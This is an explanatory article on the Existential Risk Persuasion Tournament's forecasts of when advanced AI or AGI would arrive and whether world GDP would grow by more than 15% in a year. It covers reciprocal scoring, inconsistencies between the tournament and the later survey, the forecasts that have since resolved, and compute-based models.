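# Long-run AI timelines and economic growth forecasts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

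## What the tournament asked about AI and how it scored distant forecasts

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting competition about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict and how they can improve, ran it from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants estimated the chances of disaster from nuclear weapons, disease, artificial intelligence (AI) and other sources at dates up to 2100, and tried to persuade one another. The questions about AI also covered when a very capable system would arrive and whether the world economy would ever grow by more than 15% in a year.

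FRI published the results in 2023 in *Forecasting Existential Risks*, a report of about 750 pages. Its first author is the economist Ezra Karger, FRI's research director. The second is Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive, who founded the institute with the psychologist Philip Tetlock and others. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) is a shorter journal version. Rosenberg also managed a series of follow-up posts on the AI results. One of these, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023), gathers the forecasts of when advanced AI would exist.

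Rosenberg has explained in forum comments why he thinks this sort of measurement is worth funding. People make very strong claims about what AI will soon do to the world, and others choose careers and direct money based on those claims. Numerical forecasts make the beliefs specific enough to check. He especially wants to compare people in the AI safety community with more typical experts, since governments will have to decide how far to trust each group. In his example of economic policy, governments may spend many billions responding to AI, and economists have most of the influence over that spending, but some AI researchers think the economists are badly mistaken. A record of what each group expected would help governments decide whom to listen to. Rosenberg has found typical experts and superforecasters underwhelming on AI progress, which they often underestimated, and he agrees that forecasts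 can influence a decision without improving it.

### Who took part

Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in the tournaments of the Good Judgment Project, mostly on politics and economics and over short periods. The XPT had 89 of them. The other 80 participants were experts: 32 on AI, 15 on long-run risks in general, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear weapons and 9 on climate. (FRI's follow-up posts print the totals the other way round, as 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but their own tables show 88 superforecasters answering one of the questions.)

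The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) sought experts through research organisations, university departments and company laboratories, advertised on blogs and Twitter, and chose from hundreds of applicants. The experts were not a random sample of AI researchers. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that takes existential risk unusually seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Experts also dropped out far more often than superforecasters. A reader commenting on FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gave the rates as 51% and 19%, and guessed that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. The guess is plausible and, if correct, would matter most on a subject like AI.

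The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage, FRI combined the two groups in mixed teams. In the fourth, each team could read another team's rationale, a document setting out its main arguments, and revise its own forecasts one last time. FRI gave prizes for good rationales. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022.

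The tournament was hard work, and few participants changed their minds. One remembered spending about ninety minutes on a single early forecast, waiting a week or more for comments, and knowing a dozen teammates mainly as anonymous usernames. Another pointed out that superforecasters and experts began exchanging views only after months of effort, when energy was running low.

### Scoring a forecast for 2100

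Forecasting tournaments normally score forecasts against what happened. A common formula is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The formula rewards honesty because a forecaster who believes the probability is q expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q.

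Scoring a forecast this way requires a value for the outcome, o. For a question about whether an event will happen by 2100, o is unknown until 2100 unless the event happens earlier. That is too late to pay the forecaster or for anyone to learn from the result. The lack of feedback may also change how people argue. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants behaved as if they were looking for evidence to confirm their existing views, and did so more freely as the risk of an embarrassing result became more remote.

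The XPT scored distant forecasts with reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed the method for questions that nobody can otherwise resolve. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a version in which organisers randomly assign very accurate forecasters to separate teams, and each team tries to predict the median of the other team's answers.

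In an invented example, two teams of five forecast the chance that a robot will perform a heart operation without human help by 2080. Team B's members answer 20%, 30%, 40%, 45% and 70%, so their median is 40%. Ana, on team A, predicts 35% without seeing these answers, and her teammate Ben predicts 80%. With team B's median in place of the outcome in the Brier formula, Ana's score is (0.35 − 0.40)² = 0.0025 and Ben's is (0.80 − 0.40)² = 0.16. Ana's lower score is much better, and both can learn their scores the same day instead of waiting until 2080.

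Ana cannot talk to team B when choosing her number, but she knows that its members are good forecasters who are trying to predict team A in turn. Her best plan is to study the evidence and work out what careful people would conclude from it. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes this using the idea of a Schelling point, an answer on which people can converge without communicating. If everyone expects everyone else to aim at accuracy, the accurate answer is the natural Schelling point.

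Teams scored on how well they predict each other's forecasts could match without trying to be accurate. Everyone could save effort by writing 50%, or the teams could secretly agree on a number, and nobody would gain by departing from either arrangement alone. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock therefore want ground rules that make collusion and lazy guessing impractical or unattractive. They also propose "shadowing", which means asking for a forecast about the world alongside a forecast about the other team. If the event eventually resolves, researchers can compare the two.

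There is some evidence that reciprocal scoring works. In the first of two studies in the 2021 paper, forecasters randomly assigned to it were as accurate as those scored on real outcomes, and both groups did better than a control group. But the researchers could make that comparison only because the outcomes became known. The result is weaker evidence about forecasts for 2100, because forecasters have no series of similar cases to learn from and may all rely on the same mistaken assumption.

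The main doubt about reciprocal scoring is that it rewards predicting other people rather than the world. Suppose Ben has spent his career building surgical robots and has good reasons for 80% that team B has never heard. He may also know that team B will say something near 40%. The scoring rule then rewards him for writing 40%, and his answer no longer reflects what he knows. Reciprocal scoring works best on knowledge that many forecasters share or can easily find. It does badly with an insight that only a few people have, and it cannot detect an error that everyone makes. Both problems seem plausible for AI in 2022. Karger and colleagues themselves call such measures a silver standard, an imperfect proxy that has to be justified by showing that it reduces noise or bias or predicts things that researchers can check.

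In the XPT, participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of other participants. FRI tried out bonus payments for people who did two things well: write persuasive rationales and predict the others accurately. Whether either skill goes with accuracy about the distant future is one of the things FRI hopes to learn, by comparing forecasts for 2024, 2030 and 2050 as those years arrive. (The participants who best predicted the others also tended to give lower estimates of risk.)

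### The questions about AI

For the arrival of "advanced AI", participants gave a date, along with an early and a late date to express their uncertainty. The date was that of the first single AI system, publicly known, that could do all of the following:

- reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which human judges question the system and try to expose it as a machine;
- answer questions very competently across many fields of expertise;
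- handle the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the equivalent of 100 hours of play or less.

Four programs with one skill each would not meet the definition. The definition also does not mention jobs, physical work or scientific discovery, so a system could meet it without affecting the economy much.

The Bostrom question asked for the probability that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his writing on superintelligent machines, would affirm by 2030, 2050 or 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. This meant the organisers did not have to define AGI, but forecasters had to predict both how the technology would develop and whether Bostrom would call it AGI.

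The growth question was whether, by 2100, the world's real GDP (its total output, adjusted for inflation) would in some year exceed 115% of the highest figure for any earlier full year. Because the comparison is with the highest earlier year, recovering output lost in a catastrophe would not be enough. If output fell from 100 to 80 and then recovered to 95 in a year, it would have grown by almost 19%, but the question would not resolve as yes because output would still be below 115.

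Participants also forecast some slower economic indicators, including the share of US GDP that comes from software and information services, US spending on computer research, and the share of people in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, who have a job or are looking for one. AI that replaced a great many workers would probably affect these figures, but so would ageing populations or a change in how statisticians classify firms, so the indicators are hard to interpret, though easy to check. Further questions covered the price of computing power, spending on the largest training runs and the efficiency of algorithms. FRI later put the answers into a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that estimates when the computing power for transformative AI will be affordable.

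### The survey afterwards

After the tournament, FRI surveyed participants from November 2022 to February 2023 and put some questions more directly. It asked how likely AGI was by 2070, defining AGI as either cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour or an equally profound transformation brought about by AI. It also asked how likely "transformative AI" was by the same year, defining the term by the 115% threshold from the growth question. Read literally, that definition includes explosive growth from any cause. FRI also repeated the growth question for 2100 and asked how strongly participants agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years.

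Unlike in the tournament, FRI offered no reward for accuracy, and participants did not work on their answers together. However, more people answered each AI question than in the tournament, according to the counts in Hadshar. "Domain experts" here are the AI experts, and "all experts" includes them.

| Question | Superforecasters | All experts | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI (tournament) | 32–34 | 23–24 | 9 |
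| Bostrom question (tournament) | 27–32 | 12–15 | 5 |
| Growth above 15% by 2100 (tournament, survey respondents only) | 34 | 10 | 5 |
| AGI by 2070 (survey) | 78 | 59 | 23 |
| Growth above 15% by 2100 (survey) | 78 | 58 | 23 |

The survey period also includes OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The tournament forecasts all predate the release, while the survey medians may mix answers from before and after it. Differences between the two sets of numbers therefore have too many possible causes to single one out. For example, the domain experts' median probability of growth above 15% was 25% in the tournament and 5% in the survey, but the first figure comes from five people and the second from twenty-three.

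### Medians and small samples

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) reports medians because a few extreme answers can shift an average a lot. If four people say 1% and a fifth says 90%, the average is almost 19%, which is nobody's view, while the median is 1%. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that on the short-run questions, median forecasts were more accurate than individual participants by roughly one standard deviation, although they did not beat extending past trends.

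The median of five answers is just the third-highest, so it is an imprecise estimate of what AI experts as a whole believe. Even if the five were a random sample of all AI experts, the range from their lowest answer to their highest would contain the median for all AI experts only about 94% of the time. With 34 people, the range from the twelfth answer to the twenty-third would be equally reliable. That is much better, but the range could still be wide if opinions were scattered, as the domain experts' were. During the tournament, the standard deviation of their answers to the Bostrom question roughly tripled, while that of the superforecasters fell by 42%. In a group of five, one or two people changing their minds could account for much of the increase.

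The Unjournal (2024), which publishes evaluations of research, released two evaluations of the XPT report, in which the evaluators asked for further statistical metrics and inference, among other things. The Unjournal later used an AI model to compare the report with the journal version. The comparison indicated that the authors had not adopted this suggestion, though The Unjournal acknowledged that the comparison might be wrong or the change unwarranted. More statistics would not fix the selection problem, because the participants whose forecasts produced these medians had volunteered for a long tournament about existential risk, and most of them did not answer the questions on AI timelines.

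## When forecasters expected advanced or general AI

The XPT defined advanced AI as the first single system to pass all of the tournament's four tests. The superforecasters' median date for it was 2060. The median was 2046 both for the nine AI experts who answered and for experts of all kinds. All of these groups were very unsure. A typical superforecaster gave a 5% chance that the system would exist by 2035 and a 5% chance that it would still not exist in 2120.

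Hadshar gives these dates along with the answers to the Bostrom question and to the postmortem survey's question about AGI:

| Forecast | Superforecasters | All experts | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI, median date (90% range) | 2060 (2035–2120) | 2046 (2029–2097) | 2046 (2029–2100) |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
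| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
| AGI by 2070 (survey) | 13% | 25% | 20% |

Each range in the first row runs from a group's median answer for the early date to its median answer for the late date. The ranges therefore show how uncertain a typical forecaster was, and a group whose members disagreed widely could still have a narrow range.

On the Bostrom question, the groups came close to agreeing about 2100 and differed mainly on how soon. The domain experts' probability was nine times the superforecasters' for 2030, a little over twice for 2050 and less than 1.2 times for 2100. If the probability rises in a straight line between 2050 and 2100, it passes 50% in about 2077 for superforecasters and 2055 for domain experts. Most people in both groups thought AGI would probably come this century, and they were some twenty years apart on when. (Only five domain experts answered,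 so their side of the comparison is shaky.)

Other forecasters at the time mostly expected AI sooner than the superforecasters did. On the day the XPT closed, users of the forecasting website Metaculus predicted a weaker version of AGI in 2028 and a stronger one in 2040. The XPT's four tests are harder than the weaker version and easier than the stronger one, yet the superforecasters' date was at least twenty years later than Metaculus's date for the stronger version. Three surveys of machine-learning researchers, published between 2017 and 2019, had medians between 2060 and 2068, but they asked when machines would outperform people at every task, which is much harder than passing the XPT's tests.

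### Why the survey answers were lower

The survey's figures for AGI by 2070 are hard to reconcile with the answers to the Bostrom question. Superforecasters gave a median of 13% for 2070 in the survey but 20.5% for 2050 on the Bostrom question, even though anything that happens by 2050 has also happened by 2070. Linear interpolation between their Bostrom answers for 2050 (20.5%) and 2100 (74.8%) gives about 42% for 2070. Domain experts similarly gave 20% for 2070 in the survey but 46% for 2050 on the Bostrom question.

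The forecasts may differ because the two questions set different standards. The survey's definition was probably harder to meet, since Bostrom might affirm that AGI exists while it is still too expensive, or robots still too clumsy, to replace human labour. A superforecaster could consistently hold both 42% and 13% by assuming a large but not absurd gap between the two standards, with AI still falling short of the survey's definition in about seven of every ten futures where Bostrom had affirmed AGI by 2070.

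The survey also drew many more superforecasters, 78 against about thirty for the Bostrom question. Hadshar checked whether the tournament forecasters who went on to take the survey were unusual, and found that their median answers to the Bostrom question, 21% for 2050 and 74.9% for 2100, were almost the same as the whole group's. But this check does not show whether the other fifty or so superforecasters, who had skipped the Bostrom question, were more sceptical about AI. Comparing the two groups' survey answers would show whether they were.

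Incentives are a weaker explanation. Participants probably thought less carefully about an unpaid survey, which would make their answers more varied, but it isn't clear why it would make them so much lower. If anything, the release of ChatGPT during the survey period should have raised the answers.

The form of a question affected the answers. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a probability of at least 50%, yet about 38% agreed or strongly agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years (by the end of 2072). Among experts, the shares were 36% and 61%. Both questions were in the same unpaid survey, and two extra years cannot explain so large a difference. Participants seem to have been more willing to agree with a statement than to give the probability it implied, which suggests that many had no settled number in mind. This doesn't explain the gap with the Bostrom question, which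 also asked for a probability. The difference in definitions remains the best explanation of that gap, since it would lower the survey figure for all three groups.

### The arguments for early and late arrival

Each team in the tournament wrote up its members' reasons. Forecasters who gave early dates pointed to the language and image models of the previous two years. One team thought that if language models kept improving as they had between GPT-2 and GPT-3, a system might pass the Turing test within a decade. Teammates who gave later dates replied that a couple of years was too short a period to extrapolate from. The idea of AI was about 75 years old, and many people had made optimistic predictions that failed to allow for the difficulties.

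Much of the dispute was about the scaling hypothesis, which holds that bigger models with more data and computing power would lead to AGI without any new theoretical breakthrough. Sceptics expected deep learning to reach a limit, as earlier methods had. One team compared progress to an S-shaped curve, whose early part looks like exponential growth. If capability in year t is L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))), where L is the ceiling, k is the growth rate and m is the year of fastest growth, then long before m it is almost exactly L·e^(k(t − m)), which is exponential growth. Measurements from that period can be used to estimate k, but they fit a low ceiling reached soon and a high ceiling reached later equally well.

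This is a good reason not to extend a trend for decades with confidence, but it doesn't imply that the ceiling is near. Another team accepted that scaling would probably meet obstacles it could not overcome. The team still thought its members might be drastically underestimating AI, because researchers had the rest of the century and would not have to remove every obstacle.

Many forecasters thought generality would be harder to achieve than any single skill. They expected AI to answer questions and write programs long before one system could pass all four tests. One team cited driverless cars, where the first 90% of the problem had taken about 10% of the work. Others cited Gato, a 2022 DeepMind model that could play games, describe images and control a robot arm, as evidence that one system could learn very different tasks. Some forecasters also doubted that anyone would build a system for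 exactly these four tests. The tests might then go unpassed until a much better system could pass them incidentally, and its developers might not demonstrate that it could learn *Montezuma's Revenge*.

Some teams doubted that there would be enough data and money to sustain progress. They argued that most human behaviour has never been turned into data, so AI would have nothing to train on for most tasks. One team calculated that if training costs kept growing as they had up to 2018, they would reach $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the whole budget of even the biggest companies. Others replied that a new technology, such as optical hardware, could suddenly make computing much cheaper.

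Forecasters also disagreed about outside events. War could halt research or start an arms race, and governments might deliberately slow AI down if people became afraid of it. Some participants thought there was more than a 5% chance that humanity would go extinct first, so their late date was "never". One team borrowed Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a simulation whose operators would not let us build AGI.

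Finally, teams disagreed about whose forecasts to trust. Some relied on people who had long studied the question, such as Ajeya Cotra and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and on Metaculus, whose users had a good forecasting record. Others replied that AI enthusiasts, including Kurzweil, had long been too optimistic and that Metaculus might share their bias. This objection had some merit in 2022 but was a poor guide to the next three years.

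Months of discussion brought the superforecasters' dates for advanced AI closer together. The standard deviation of their dates fell by 38%, while the domain experts' rose by 35%. The Bostrom question showed the same pattern with larger changes. But Karger and colleagues found that neither group had much effect on the other's views. The superforecasters may have learned from each other, or they may have drifted towards a comfortable consensus, which reciprocal scoring would also have rewarded.

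### How the first AI forecasts turned out

By the middle of 2025, researchers knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the forecasts with what had happened, and four of the outcomes concerned how capable AI had become. The table shows the probability that each group had given to the actual result:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
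|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The domain experts gave each of the four outcomes a probability two to four times as high as the superforecasters did. The outcomes are closely related, because language models that improve faster than expected will do better on all four tests at once, so the evidence is closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. Multiplying the four ratios would favour the domain experts by about 65 to 1, but only if the outcomes were independent.

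Domain experts had an advantage on AI, but experts were not more accurate overall. Across all 38 questions, the best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be due to chance. On climate technology, for example, domain experts did worse than superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and domain experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and domain experts 0.60 million.

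In both fields, the specialists expected faster progress than the generalists, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. Four related outcomes are too few to tell whether the AI experts understood their field better or had the usual enthusiasm of specialists and happened to work in a field that moved quickly.

FRI looked for a link between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risk by dividing participants into four groups, from least to most accurate, and comparing their estimates of the risks facing humanity by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Participants who believed that AI was very dangerous were about as likely to have forecast well as those who thought the danger remote. The test is weak because many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that did not happen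 or quantities that change slowly, and individual forecasters could not beat a simple rule that nothing would change. Questions like these would hardly reveal an ability to foresee sudden change.

### Forecasts of AGI in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now has a larger source of forecasts called LEAP, which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Its 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere make forecasts about AI every month, and superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. FRI asked them about AGI in April and May 2026 and reported the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

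Panellists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's members would agree that AGI exists. FRI defined AGI as a commercially available system that does better than a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour. (A footnote in the same post describes a stricter standard, under which the system must beat the best human performance on the vast majority of such tasks.) The median probability was 80% among both experts and superforecasters. Among those who supposed it would happen, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

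These years are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, and the panel gave a 20% chance that it would not. The overall probability that AGI arrives by a given year is therefore 0.8 times the conditional probability. The experts' conditional probabilities were 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so their overall probabilities were 20%, 40% and 60%. An overall probability of 50% requires a conditional probability of 62.5% (0.5/0.8), which is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the experts' overall median is near 2057. The superforecasters' overall median would also be later than 2047. Combining medians from two questions gives only approximate results, but ignoring the 20% makes the panel sound considerably more confident than it was.

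Superforecasters have probably moved a long way from the 13% in the 2022 survey, but the definitions behind these answers differ too much to show how far. The survey's AGI had to be cheap and fully replace human labour, or else transform the world to the same degree. LEAP's AGI can cost more than the workers it outperforms and needs no robots. The Bostrom question depends on one philosopher's opinion, while LEAP's depends on a panel's. The people answering were also different.

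Asking the same people the same question twice gives better evidence of whether they changed their minds. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked how important AI would be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, the writer Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the average forecast rose from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, which roughly halved the gap between the groups. On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do. For example, they expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030.

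Other researchers' forecasts have also moved earlier. In surveys from 2016 and 2022, the median date for human-level machine intelligence was about 2060. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* describes a later survey in which the median was more than a decade earlier. Individual forecasts still vary widely. In a discussion summarised in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, while Ege Erdil's median for full automation was 2040.

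### The open questions at the end of 2026

Two of the four tests for advanced AI no longer look difficult. The MMLU results show that models can answer questions in many fields at a high level. In programming, METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, found in May 2026 that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a person about three hours, which is much longer than interview exercises take.

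The Turing test and the Atari game are harder to judge. A very capable machine might still fail to pass for human through two hours of hostile questioning, and could even give itself away by answering too fast or showing too much knowledge. Patel reports Erdil's prediction that AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online shop for computer games, in 2027, so Erdil presumably thinks that current systems cannot do it yet. But *Montezuma's Revenge* is a single old game, and long before a system could beat everything on Steam, it might be able to learn this one in 100 hours.

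A single system also has to pass all four tests, and the results have to be public. The forecasters who worried in 2022 that developers might not bother with the game may have had the best argument for a late date, though it concerns how the question would resolve and is little evidence of how capable AI would be. If someone demonstrates such a system before 2029, it will have arrived earlier than all three groups' 90% ranges.

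Bostrom does not appear to have said that AGI exists. *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning* (Al-Sibai, 2025) reports that in September 2025 he thought the world was "on the track towards" it. When Raskin asked him in *Interview with Nick Bostrom* how he felt about AI overtaking him as a writer, he replied that all human skills "will be surpassed", which puts the event in the future.

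Bostrom's remarks of September 2026 come closer. CINA Radio's *Artificial Intelligence Sentient, Self-Aware* (2026) carried an NDTV item in which he said that AI agents had, for all practical purposes, attained human-like consciousness. Andhrajyothy's *ఏఐ ఇప్పటికే మనుషుల్లా ఆలోచిస్తోంది* (2026), a report in Telugu, adds that he credited some agents with self-awareness, awareness of their situation and moral reasoning. These claims concern what AI agents are like, not whether they can do everything a person can. An agent could be conscious without being generally intelligent, and the reverse may also be possible.

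The superforecasters' 1% for 2030 now looks too low, given how badly they underestimated AI on the questions that have resolved. The domain experts' 9% is easier to defend. LEAP's experts gave only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, as they define it, but Bostrom could apply a lower standard.

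## Whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a year

The XPT's growth question was whether the world's real GDP would exceed its previous annual peak by more than 15% in at least one year. Because the comparison was with the previous peak, merely recovering from a slump would not count. At 3% annual growth, which is about normal for the world economy, output doubles in about 23 years, compared with about five years at 15%. (The doubling time at an annual growth rate g is ln 2 / ln(1 + g).)

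The world economy has never grown by more than 15% in a year. The main reason to think it might is that AI could end the shortage of workers. A company can buy more machines, but the number of people available to run them grows slowly. If AI could do their work, and research as well, extra output would pay for more machines and more AI, which would produce still more output and better technology. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews models in which this feedback makes growth accelerate. It also cites an estimate by Erdil and Besiroglu (2024) that the odds of explosive growth by 2100 are roughly even if someone develops AI that can broadly substitute for human labour. Regulation, physical limits or trouble controlling the AI could prevent such growth, and industries where AI is of little use could hold back the overall rate.

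Most XPT participants thought such a year unlikely this century. Hadshar gives these median probabilities for 2100:

| Growth above 15% by 2100 | Superforecasters | All experts | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament | 2.75% | 19% | 25% |
| Postmortem survey | 3% | 10% | 5% |

The superforecasters gave almost the same answer in the tournament and the survey, but the domain experts' median fell by four-fifths, from nine times the superforecasters' figure to less than twice as high. In the survey, the domain experts' median was half the figure for all experts.

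The tournament's 25% comes from five people, all of whom also took the survey. At least three of them gave 25% or more, while at least twelve of the survey's 23 domain experts gave 5% or less. If the five kept to their answers, at least ten of the other eighteen would have given 5% or less. The claim that AI experts saw a one-in-four chance of explosive growth is therefore based on five people whose colleagues mostly disagreed with them. The survey's 5% comes from a larger sample, but other answers in the same survey contradict it.

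### A higher probability for an earlier date

The survey defined transformative AI (TAI) by the same growth threshold. Its median forecasts for TAI by 2070 were 3.75% for superforecasters, 16% for all experts and 15% for domain experts. Each is higher than the same group's median for 2100, even though the later date allows thirty more years to reach the threshold.

The median could not be lower for 2100 than for 2070 if every expert's forecasts were consistent. Twenty-three domain experts answered each question, presumably the same people. At least twelve of them gave 15% or more for 2070. If all twelve had given at least as much for 2100, the median for 2100 could not have been 5%, so at least one must have given the later date a lower probability. There were probably several, because one would be enough only if all the others had given either 5% or less for both dates or 15% or more for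 both.

The wording is the most likely cause. The question about 2070 used the phrase "transformative AI", while the one about 2100 mentioned only GDP. Some respondents probably considered how likely AI was to transform the world and paid little attention to the growth rate in the definition. The superforecasters' discrepancy is less than one percentage point and hardly matters, but the domain experts' is large. Someone who believes 15% for 2070 should give at least 15% for 2100, and 15% is midway between the survey's 5% and the tournament's 25%. The experts' answers don't support any single figure for 2100, whereas the superforecasters' answers were between 2.75% and 3.75% regardless of how FRI asked.

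### AI that replaces workers without explosive growth

All three groups thought AGI by 2070 more likely than growth-defined TAI by 2070. The ratio of the TAI median to the AGI median is about 0.3 for superforecasters (whose AGI median was 13%), 0.64 for all experts (25%) and 0.75 for domain experts (20%).

If explosive growth could come only from AGI, each forecaster's ratio would be the probability of explosive growth by 2070 given AGI by 2070. A ratio of 0.3 would then mean a 70% chance that output would not grow by more than 15% in any year before the deadline, even though AI could cheaply do all human work or had transformed the world just as deeply. Forecasters could believe this because they expected laws, slow adoption or shortages of resources other than labor to hold the economy back. Late arrival could also lower the ratio, since AGI that arrived in 2068 would have only two years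 to affect GDP.

The ratio of two medians is only a rough guide to what individual forecasters thought. Suppose three forecasters give probabilities of 10%, 20% and 60% for AGI and, in the same order, 1%, 18% and 6% for growth-defined TAI. The medians are 20% and 6%, so their ratio is 0.3, but the forecasters' own ratios are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1, none of which is close to 0.3. The definitions also overlap imperfectly, since growth from some other cause would count as TAI even without AGI. Even so, the difference between the groups is large enough to suggest that superforecasters doubted the economic effects of AGI more than experts did, as well as doubting that it would arrive.

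### What models of computing power implied

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published the model that FRI later combined with the participants' forecasts about computing. Cotra estimated how much computation training a transformative system would take with 2020 methods. She based the estimate on comparisons with biology, such as the amount of computation a human brain performs, and gave it as a probability distribution to reflect her uncertainty. She then forecast the price of computation, the most anyone would spend on training a system, and how fast better algorithms would reduce the computation needed.

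If a developer can spend S dollars in a given year and each dollar buys F operations, it can afford a training run of up to S × F operations. Suppose training a transformative system would have taken R operations in 2020, and better algorithms have since reduced this to R × A, where A is a fraction. Training is affordable once S × F is at least R × A. Since R is uncertain, the model's probability for each year is the share of Cotra's distribution for R that meets this condition.

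Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, kept Cotra's distribution and replaced her other forecasts with the superforecasters' medians:

| | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Time for that spending to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
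| Time for algorithms to halve the computation needed | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Probability that training is affordable by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
| Probability that training is affordable by 2100 | 78% | 60% |

Spending growth makes the most difference, and the price of computation also matters. If these rates held for 25 years, Cotra's rates would multiply the affordable computation by about a million, and the superforecasters' by about 540. Superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, but their question covered only image recognition up to 2030.

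Many forecasters simply multiplied the current cost of training by a modest amount. Some argued that costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years, or that a shortage of data would keep models small. Those who expected costs to grow faster pointed to competition between rich companies and to the money that better AI would earn. Some participants used outdated chip prices and unknowingly predicted that computation would cost more in future than it already did.

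The $35 million forecast for 2024 was already too low by 2023. Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that training GPT-4 in August 2022 had cost about $50 million. That was two months before the tournament closed, though OpenAI had not yet released the model. The forecast of slow growth mattered more, because if costs doubled every 8.4 years, the largest run would cost only about $300 million in 2050.

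With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, over nine times the 3.75% they gave when asked directly. FRI's posts give different median dates for the model, about 2080 in one and about 2090 in the other. Interpolating between 35% in 2070 and 60% in 2100 puts the median at 2088, so 2090 fits the model's output better.

FRI warned that participants would probably not have accepted the model's assumptions, especially its estimate of how much computation transformative AI needs, so the model's outputs are not the superforecasters' opinion of when transformative AI will arrive. The two percentages also measure different things. Cotra's is the probability that someone could afford to train a system with an impact like that of the Industrial Revolution, while the survey asked whether the world economy would actually grow by more than 15%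 in a year.

Epoch's Direct Approach, a model released in 2023, gives an even wider gap. It works much like Cotra's but estimates the computation needed by using scaling laws, the measured relation between a model's performance and the resources used to train it. In *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, Hadshar reports that superforecasters' inputs gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070 and experts' gave 65%, compared with 76% for Epoch's own. (One line of the post gives 35% and 46% for the two groups, which contradicts its own table.) Spending again made the most difference. Epoch assumed that it would grow by 34% to 91% a year, while superforecasters expected 6% to 11%.

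Slow growth in computing therefore explains only part of the superforecasters' scepticism. Even with the superforecasters' own spending forecasts, both models produce probabilities about ten times the superforecasters' direct answer or more. Most superforecasters must also have doubted that this much computation would be enough, or that the resulting AI would cause explosive economic growth.

### Forecasts of US growth in 2026

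FRI has since studied growth in more detail, though only for the United States. From October 2025 to February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, people who work on AI in companies or policy organisations, superforecasters and the public. Their final expert sample had 69 economists and 52 AI experts. The survey took respondents eight hours on average. They forecast the economy as they really expected it to develop, and again under three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030:

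- Under slow progress, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- Under moderate progress, it can handle almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- Under rapid progress, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory.

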